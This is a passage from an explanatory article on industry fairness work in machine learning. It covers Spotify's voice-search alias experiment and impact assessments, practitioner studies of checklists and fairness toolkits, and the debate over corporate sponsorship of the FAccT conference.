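Springer and Cramer checked this for individual tracks. They took flagged tracks from the top 1,000 in the US and excluded those whose titles were not in English or contained ethnic slurs, which left 50. They then paid crowdworkers 50 cents a task to record requests, and collected at least 15 recordings of each type for every track. The workers' musical tastes made no difference because the researchers told them which song to request.

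The researchers ran the recordings through the same speech recogniser and search. If more than a third of the requests for a track by title and artist led to the right song, they treated the track as a false alarm. Ten of the 50 tracks met this fairly lenient threshold. The other 40 had a real problem with the interface, so different tastes can't be the whole explanation.

This doesn't directly confirm the genre percentages, which come from the larger set of 5,000 tracks. But even if a fifth of the flagged tracks in that set were also false alarms, and all of those were hip-hop, removing them would leave 80 of every 100 flagged tracks, 38 of them hip-hop. That is 47.5%, compared with 36% of the full set. Tastes could account for some of the gap, but probably not all.

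### Adding aliases

Springer and Cramer also used the recordings to fix the problem. For each of the 40 tracks, they picked the most common mistaken transcription of the title or artist and made it an alias, an extra name that leads the search to the right track. If the speech recogniser wrote "skater boy", the listener would now get "Sk8er Boi".

The researchers randomly chose 20 of the 40 tracks to receive aliases, then compared each group's voice finds in the seven days before and after the change. Most of the treated tracks had what the researchers called "explosive growth", though six grew less. The test statistic implies that only one treated track lost finds, and that its change was the smallest in the group. The untreated tracks showed no significant change.

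A control group was necessary because use of the interface seems to have been growing anyway. Two of the untreated tracks also became findable, perhaps because the speech recognition company had updated its service. A regression that directly compared the changes in the two groups also found a significant difference (p < 0.001). Because the tracks were randomly assigned and the result was so clear, this is good evidence that aliases work, at least for a week and for popular songs.

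The Spotify case is weaker evidence about the artists who most need help. Springer and Cramer expected the recogniser to do worse with less popular music, because its vocabulary is less likely to include the names. Yet their method works best for songs with many streams, since songs found by voice only a few times provide too little data to compare. Tracks in other languages also got no aliases. One slide shows how such tracks could be misheard, with a request for "Dile Que Tu Me Quieres" transcribed as "Delicate Tony Curious".

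The researchers left out titles containing slurs because they didn't want to pay people to say them aloud. They recognised that a real service would have to deal with these songs, since artists sometimes reclaim slurs or use them for social commentary.

Being easier to find may not suit every artist. Some bands in the witch house genre seem to use symbols in their names to stay obscure. But Chvrches reportedly chose the "v" so that Google searches for the band wouldn't return actual churches. The spelling makes the band harder to find by voice, because a voice interface will transcribe the correctly pronounced name as "churches".

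### From a checklist to a hundred assessments

Spotify later moved from voluntary tools to a formal process, the algorithmic impact assessment, in which a team reviews the harm its system might do and identifies where the system needs closer study. Spotify's *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice* (2022) reported that the company had assessed more than a hundred systems in less than a year. Spotify compared the assessments to maps that highlight trouble spots. It put the resulting work on teams' roadmaps, where bias work had been competing for a place in 2018.

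Spotify had also tried fairness toolkits, software packages meant to make research methods easy to use. Its researchers were excited when these appeared, and worked with product teams to test which ones were compatible with the company's recommendation systems. They concluded that the toolkits needed more work before they would be effective in practice. Spotify didn't say which toolkits it had tried or what had gone wrong.

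Spotify credited the assessments with improvements in recommendations and search, better data for tracking its impact, less use of unnecessary data, and extra safety mechanisms. It gave no measurements of these.

Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) gave a fuller account in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*. They analysed 107 assessments and interviewed eight employees at a large audio-streaming platform. They don't name the platform, but Cramer and two other authors had worked at Spotify, and their list of results is almost the same as Spotify's.

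The form had more than two dozen questions, including one about realistic worst-case scenarios, and each team had a trained representative to help. Teams identified problems specific to their products. For example, one system made compilations only for artists who had released a minimum number of tracks. Other teams worried that listeners in new markets would get less relevant recommendations because there was less data about them, or that a fraud detector would wrongly flag certain groups as abusing their accounts.

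Many of the difficulties from 2019 remained. Teams lacked baselines, thresholds for action and ways to measure long-term effects, and they wanted dashboards that broke results down by group. Academic frameworks often seemed "too vague or broad" to lead to action, even after training. Some teams had inherited old systems that nobody fully understood, and others depended on data from a team whose priorities they couldn't influence. Ashar and colleagues found that people who did the assessments only because it was "the right thing to do" weren't always motivated, and recommended recognising the work and including it in goals and performance reviews.

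This is Spotify's account of its own work. The company supported the 2024 research, and outsiders can't repeat it because the assessments contain trade secrets. Employees have reasons to be polite about their employer's programme, so their complaints are more credible than the list of achievements. Ashar and colleagues sorted the harms into themes but didn't report how often each occurred or how much any repair helped. The assessments relied on what product teams could foresee, and the researchers left it to future work to involve people who may have experienced the harms. The alias experiment, though also Spotify's own, is much stronger evidence of benefit because it had a control group and a measured result.

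By the time the 2024 paper appeared, Cramer had left Spotify and founded PaperMoon.AI, a San Francisco startup that works on AI quality and safety. Cramer's job at Spotify had grown into Director of Algorithmic Impact & Responsibility. According to a speaker biography from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, Cramer led Spotify's responsible AI strategy and set up its data teams.

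## How was it received, and did later research bear it out?

The tutorial left few public traces. Bird, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) listed it among seven related talks and tutorials in *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, their half-day tutorial on much the same subject at the Web Conference in San Francisco in May 2019. The listing shows that people in the field knew of Cramer's session, but not that they used it.

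Wood-Doughty and Pardo's *Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics*, a 2021 lecture at Northwestern University, is better evidence that the tutorial was used. It credits the tutorial on its first slide, links to the recording and takes most of its second half from the tutorial's slides. It covers the types of harm and the machine learning lifecycle, with newer examples such as Twitter's photo-cropping software. Its closing points stress that fairness questions arise throughout the lifecycle, but don't mention the interview study or Spotify.

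It is hard to say what the audience thought of Cramer's session. One attendee published detailed notes on the 2019 conference but had gone to other tutorials, on the history of testing and on IBM's fairness toolkit.

The paper that Holstein presented there is much better known than the tutorial, and many later studies of practitioners build on it. But anyone could read the paper without having heard of the 90-minute tutorial in Atlanta, so the paper's influence is weak evidence of the tutorial's.

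Interest in the subject continued. The same conference scheduled a 90-minute session for 29 January 2020, exactly a year after the tutorial, at which six companies would describe their fairness work to up to 40 people. FAT*'s *Bridging the Gap from AI Ethics Research to Practice* (2020) lists speakers from Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Salesforce, the identity-checking company Yoti and the recruitment software company Pymetrics. There is no sign that the tutorial prompted this session, though some of the lessons were similar. The main lesson of Krishnaram Kenthapadi's talk, on making LinkedIn's search for job candidates fairer, was that product, legal, public relations and engineering teams have to agree first.

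Pymetrics brought a problem that shows why the choice of groups matters. A hiring model can look fair worldwide and still be unfair to salespeople in Ohio. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply worldwide and the model passes 400 of each. If 100 of the women and 100 of the men are salespeople in Ohio, the model could pass 30 of those women and 50 of those men, then pass 370 of the other women and 350 of the other men.

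*FAccT 2022 CRAFT Summary* (Baxter, 2022) describes another workshop on moving from research to practice, which also covered public policy and regulation.

### When checklists fail

Much of the research that tests the tutorial's claims comes from its presenters. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach worked on the main study of checklists, Cramer on a study of organisations and Holstein on one of toolkits. Their agreement with the tutorial is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from independent researchers would be, although the people they interviewed could have contradicted them.

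Cramer wrote in a recap that checklists are useful for teaching, but that each product needs its own methods. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to examine what else a checklist needs. Most existing checklists seemed to have had little input from their intended users, though Madaio and colleagues named Spotify's as an exception.

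They began with 14 interviews and drafted a checklist that covered a system from first idea to use after release. In 27 workshops, participants stuck notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on those that would be especially easy or difficult. In the later workshops, they also reacted to storyboards of a team using the checklist well or badly.

The participants expected a checklist to fail if a company treated it as a compliance exercise. One compared it to security checklists, where people who had ticked every box believed they were "good" when "they were not good". Another warned that any item with a numerical target would be easy to game. The final checklist therefore has no thresholds, and teams are meant to "scrutinize" their plans and define their own criteria for fairness.

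A checklist can also fail because it doesn't fit the way a team works. In aviation, aircraft manufacturers often wrote the checklists for pilots, and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant or ran several together, and missed critical actions as a result. Participants wanted fairness items to come at moments when their teams already paused. They thought it would be particularly hard to get the views of the different groups a product affects and to monitor fairness after release. Even teams that tested for unfairness before release often had no process for checking it afterwards.

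The remaining obstacle was how companies worked. "I get paid to go fast," one participant said. Another felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" for raising problems when the process didn't call for it. A checklist could help, because concerns are easier to raise when the process requires it. But a team that runs out of time first drops whatever isn't official, so managers have to make the checklist official.

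Some participants wanted to go further and give managers a red, yellow or green fairness rating for each team. A rating would get attention, but it would also give teams a reason to game it. Madaio and colleagues don't resolve this conflict.

These are mostly predictions by practitioners, backed by experience from aviation and medicine. The study didn't test whether a team with the checklist built a fairer product than a team without it.

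### Who does the work

The recap also said that organisational work is as crucial as advanced machine learning methods. The most direct support comes from Rakova, Yang and colleagues' *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations who worked on fairness or on responsible AI more broadly. Fourteen worked alone on their initiatives, and 11 worked on them in their own time, outside their official jobs. By October 2020, some had left their organisations.

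The interviewees most often described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use. Many interviewees called the subject taboo where they worked. Most lacked measures that captured the effect of their work, which made it hard to get credit for, and some thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than having none.

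A few organisations had begun to review systems before release and to pay people for the work. Even in these organisations, progress often depended on an individual. One interviewee collected screenshots of bad results and shared them to persuade colleagues.

Rakova and colleagues chose people who were already doing fairness work, so their study can't show how common that work was. But even in this group, a striking number were volunteers with no official role in fairness, which suggests the problem wasn't just that Holstein's survey had reached the wrong employees.

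### Missing data and ready-made tools

Holstein had called for ways to audit systems without knowing each person's demographics. None of the tutorial's organisers co-wrote *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, but almost everyone interviewed for it also described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. The paper adds that the barrier varies greatly by characteristic. Nearly every company that collected its own data had people's age and gender and often used them to look for bias. Outside employment, healthcare and some financial services, few had data on race. A product manager at a social media company said that whenever the team assessed a system, people asked, "Where's race?"

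One reason is European privacy law, which gives special protection to data on race but not on age or gender. The law shaped decisions even though about 80% of the participants worked in the United States. Companies were also wary of guessing a person's race, partly because the law might require them to show people those guesses. This would remain a problem for workarounds like the SETHtimator even if they became more accurate.

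The tutorial presented missing data mainly as a research problem. The later study also treats it as a question of whether a company should have the data at all, and explicitly declines to recommend simply making collection easier. A better method for auditing with neighbourhood statistics would still be useful, but it wouldn't settle what a company should be allowed to infer about residents.

Ready-made tools can also lead practitioners to reframe a problem to fit the tool. The 11 practitioners in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* tried Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 on the problem of deciding which students needed extra tutoring. Seven first treated it as a regression problem, predicting a number such as a grade, but five of them switched to sorting students into categories after they saw that the toolkits supported this better.

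Switching to a yes-or-no label can matter to the students, because it treats someone who is slightly behind the same as someone who is failing badly, and a school with few tutors needs to know the difference. Holstein had reported that most fairness metrics suited simple decisions. Here, practitioners reduced a more complex problem to a simple decision so that the tools would fit. Only two participants objected to letting a toolkit determine the type of problem.

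Most participants also copied code from the toolkits' examples. The study's limited time may have encouraged this, but participants said they would do the same at work. In an accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. These choices make sense if people have to fit fairness work around their other work, as most people in the 2019 study did.

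### Needs in 2025 and 2026

The basic complaint persists. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, 2025) reports on 26 interviews with practitioners from 23 countries. They recognised that fairness mattered, but their practices were inconsistent, they had gaps in their knowledge, and they often put other priorities first. This range of countries makes it less likely that the 2019 findings were peculiar to a few large technology companies.

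The 2025 review *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* describes two other studies that support parts of the tutorial. In one, 33 practitioners on 10 teams struggled to choose fairness metrics and curate data, and didn't involve enough stakeholders. In the other, 31 industry professionals found that AI guidelines gave too little support in the first phases of design. Wortman Vaughan had started the lifecycle at that stage, with defining the task.

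There is much less evidence about fairness in products built on generative AI. Boufaied's interviews were about AI software in general. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who build products on large language models without a big company's evaluation resources. It concerns evaluation in general, and the gap in its title is between having results and being able to act on them. A team that struggles to act on ordinary test results will probably struggle with a fairness audit too, but the study didn't test that.

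Generative AI probably makes two of the needs from 2019 more pressing. The slides by Holstein and colleagues listed which fairness metrics suit chatbots as an open question, and far more products now include open-ended conversation. Adding training data, the usual remedy in 2019, is also harder now. A team that builds on another company's language model usually can't change the model's original training data, so it has to rely more on testing, instructions to the model and limits on what the product does.

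### Inside help and outside criticism

The tutorial recommended that researchers who want to help work with companies, which may be necessary if the companies have the data and the systems. One slide quotes an interviewee who wanted researchers to join product teams on particular problems instead of "sitting outside of the problem and critiquing it". Outside critiques can still be "extremely impactful", according to a footnote on the same slide, which cites two studies of commercial face analysis software, one by Buolamwini and Gebru and a later one by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini.

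Rakova and colleagues argue that outside audits and internal fairness work strengthen each other. Audits create pressure to act, while employees have more data and can test a product before its release. Their interviews support the point about pressure. Some employees won backing for their work by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, which had investigated COMPAS, found out about a problem. This tactic only works if the company has independent journalists and researchers to fear.

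Critics worry that working with companies makes researchers less independent. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) pointed out that technology companies sponsored the conference and employed many of its organisers. They compared this with the tobacco industry's support for scientists studying questions that didn't threaten it, such as whether heredity contributes to cancer. Such research could be sound and still help the industry, because it drew attention away from smoking. Similarly, drug companies' own trials tend to favour their products even when the methods are rigorous, partly because companies can choose which results to publish.

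Their main example was an audit of Pymetrics' hiring software that the conference published in 2021. Pymetrics paid for the audit and set its scope, and four of the eight authors worked there, including the chief executive. The audit checked the software against a US guideline on hiring, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. If half the men pass, at least 40% of the women should pass. Choosing applicants by lottery would normally meet the guideline too. Young and colleagues objected that the guideline reflects a very narrow idea of fairness. After the audit, Pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited".

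The auditors disclosed these arrangements in their published paper and said the company hadn't altered their methods or results. Young and colleagues doubted that a negative result would have reached the conference. They also disclosed a social relationship with the founder of one of Pymetrics' competitors.

They wanted a public register of research funding, open debates at the conference and many more places for activists and people with direct experience of harm. Some members of the conference community shared their concern. In a survey reported in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), respondents worried about giving key positions to people from big technology companies, and one said some questions are hard to ask in industrial research.

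Young and colleagues don't discuss the tutorial, but their general argument raises a question about it. Microsoft and Spotify both sponsored the 2019 conference, and the slides list a Microsoft or Spotify affiliation for all eight people behind the session. The tutorial examined what product teams needed. A study that started with the people a product had harmed might have ranked compensation or a ban first, and a tool for finding more training data much lower. The tutorial left room for such answers, since it told teams to involve people with different perspectives and to be willing to abandon a task, but it wasn't organised around them.

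### The case for taking the money

The conference commissioned the most detailed reply, *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, in which Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) considered Young's paper along with other criticism. In 2022, sponsors gave $365,000, nearly half of what the conference spent, and 71% of the money came from companies. Registration fees didn't cover essential costs. Barocas and Hildebrandt put the shortfall at nearly $200,000, although the essential costs they list exceed the fees by only about $150,000.

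Without sponsors, the conference would have had to raise its fees or cut its spending, which included $190,000 on travel support and accessibility grants. Either would make it harder for students, activists and people from poorer countries to attend, who include the people critics want to see there. Foundations could not simply replace companies, because many got their wealth from industry, and the money they give to an academic conference might otherwise go to groups that work directly with people affected. Barocas and Hildebrandt also describe corporate sponsorship as a kind of tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems.

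As a safeguard, the conference also put sponsors' money into a general fund and gave them no say in the choice of papers, tutorials or speakers. In 2022, its steering committee turned down sponsorship from Google and Meta.

This is a good defence of taking sponsors' money, but it includes large concessions. Eighteen of the 72 steering committee members had ties to companies that often sponsored the conference. Seven of the 18 were from Microsoft, including Wallach, Daumé and Wortman Vaughan from the tutorial. The review recommended limiting each organisation to two members and barring members from voting on matters involving their own employer or its competitors. Barocas, who also worked at Microsoft, acknowledged a conflict of interest.

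The review didn't cover sponsored research, so it doesn't address the criticism of the Pymetrics audit. Even where rules prevent sponsors from choosing papers, a company can still decide what an auditor may examine.

Research like the tutorial's sometimes requires inside access. Outsiders couldn't have run Spotify's alias experiment, because they had no access to its search system or voice request records. But access is much less useful if the company can limit the questions or keep a bad result quiet. An agreement that lets researchers choose what to test and publish whatever they find would address much of the critics' objection. It wouldn't cover harms that no company invites anyone to study, and for those the field needs researchers and journalists who can work without permission.
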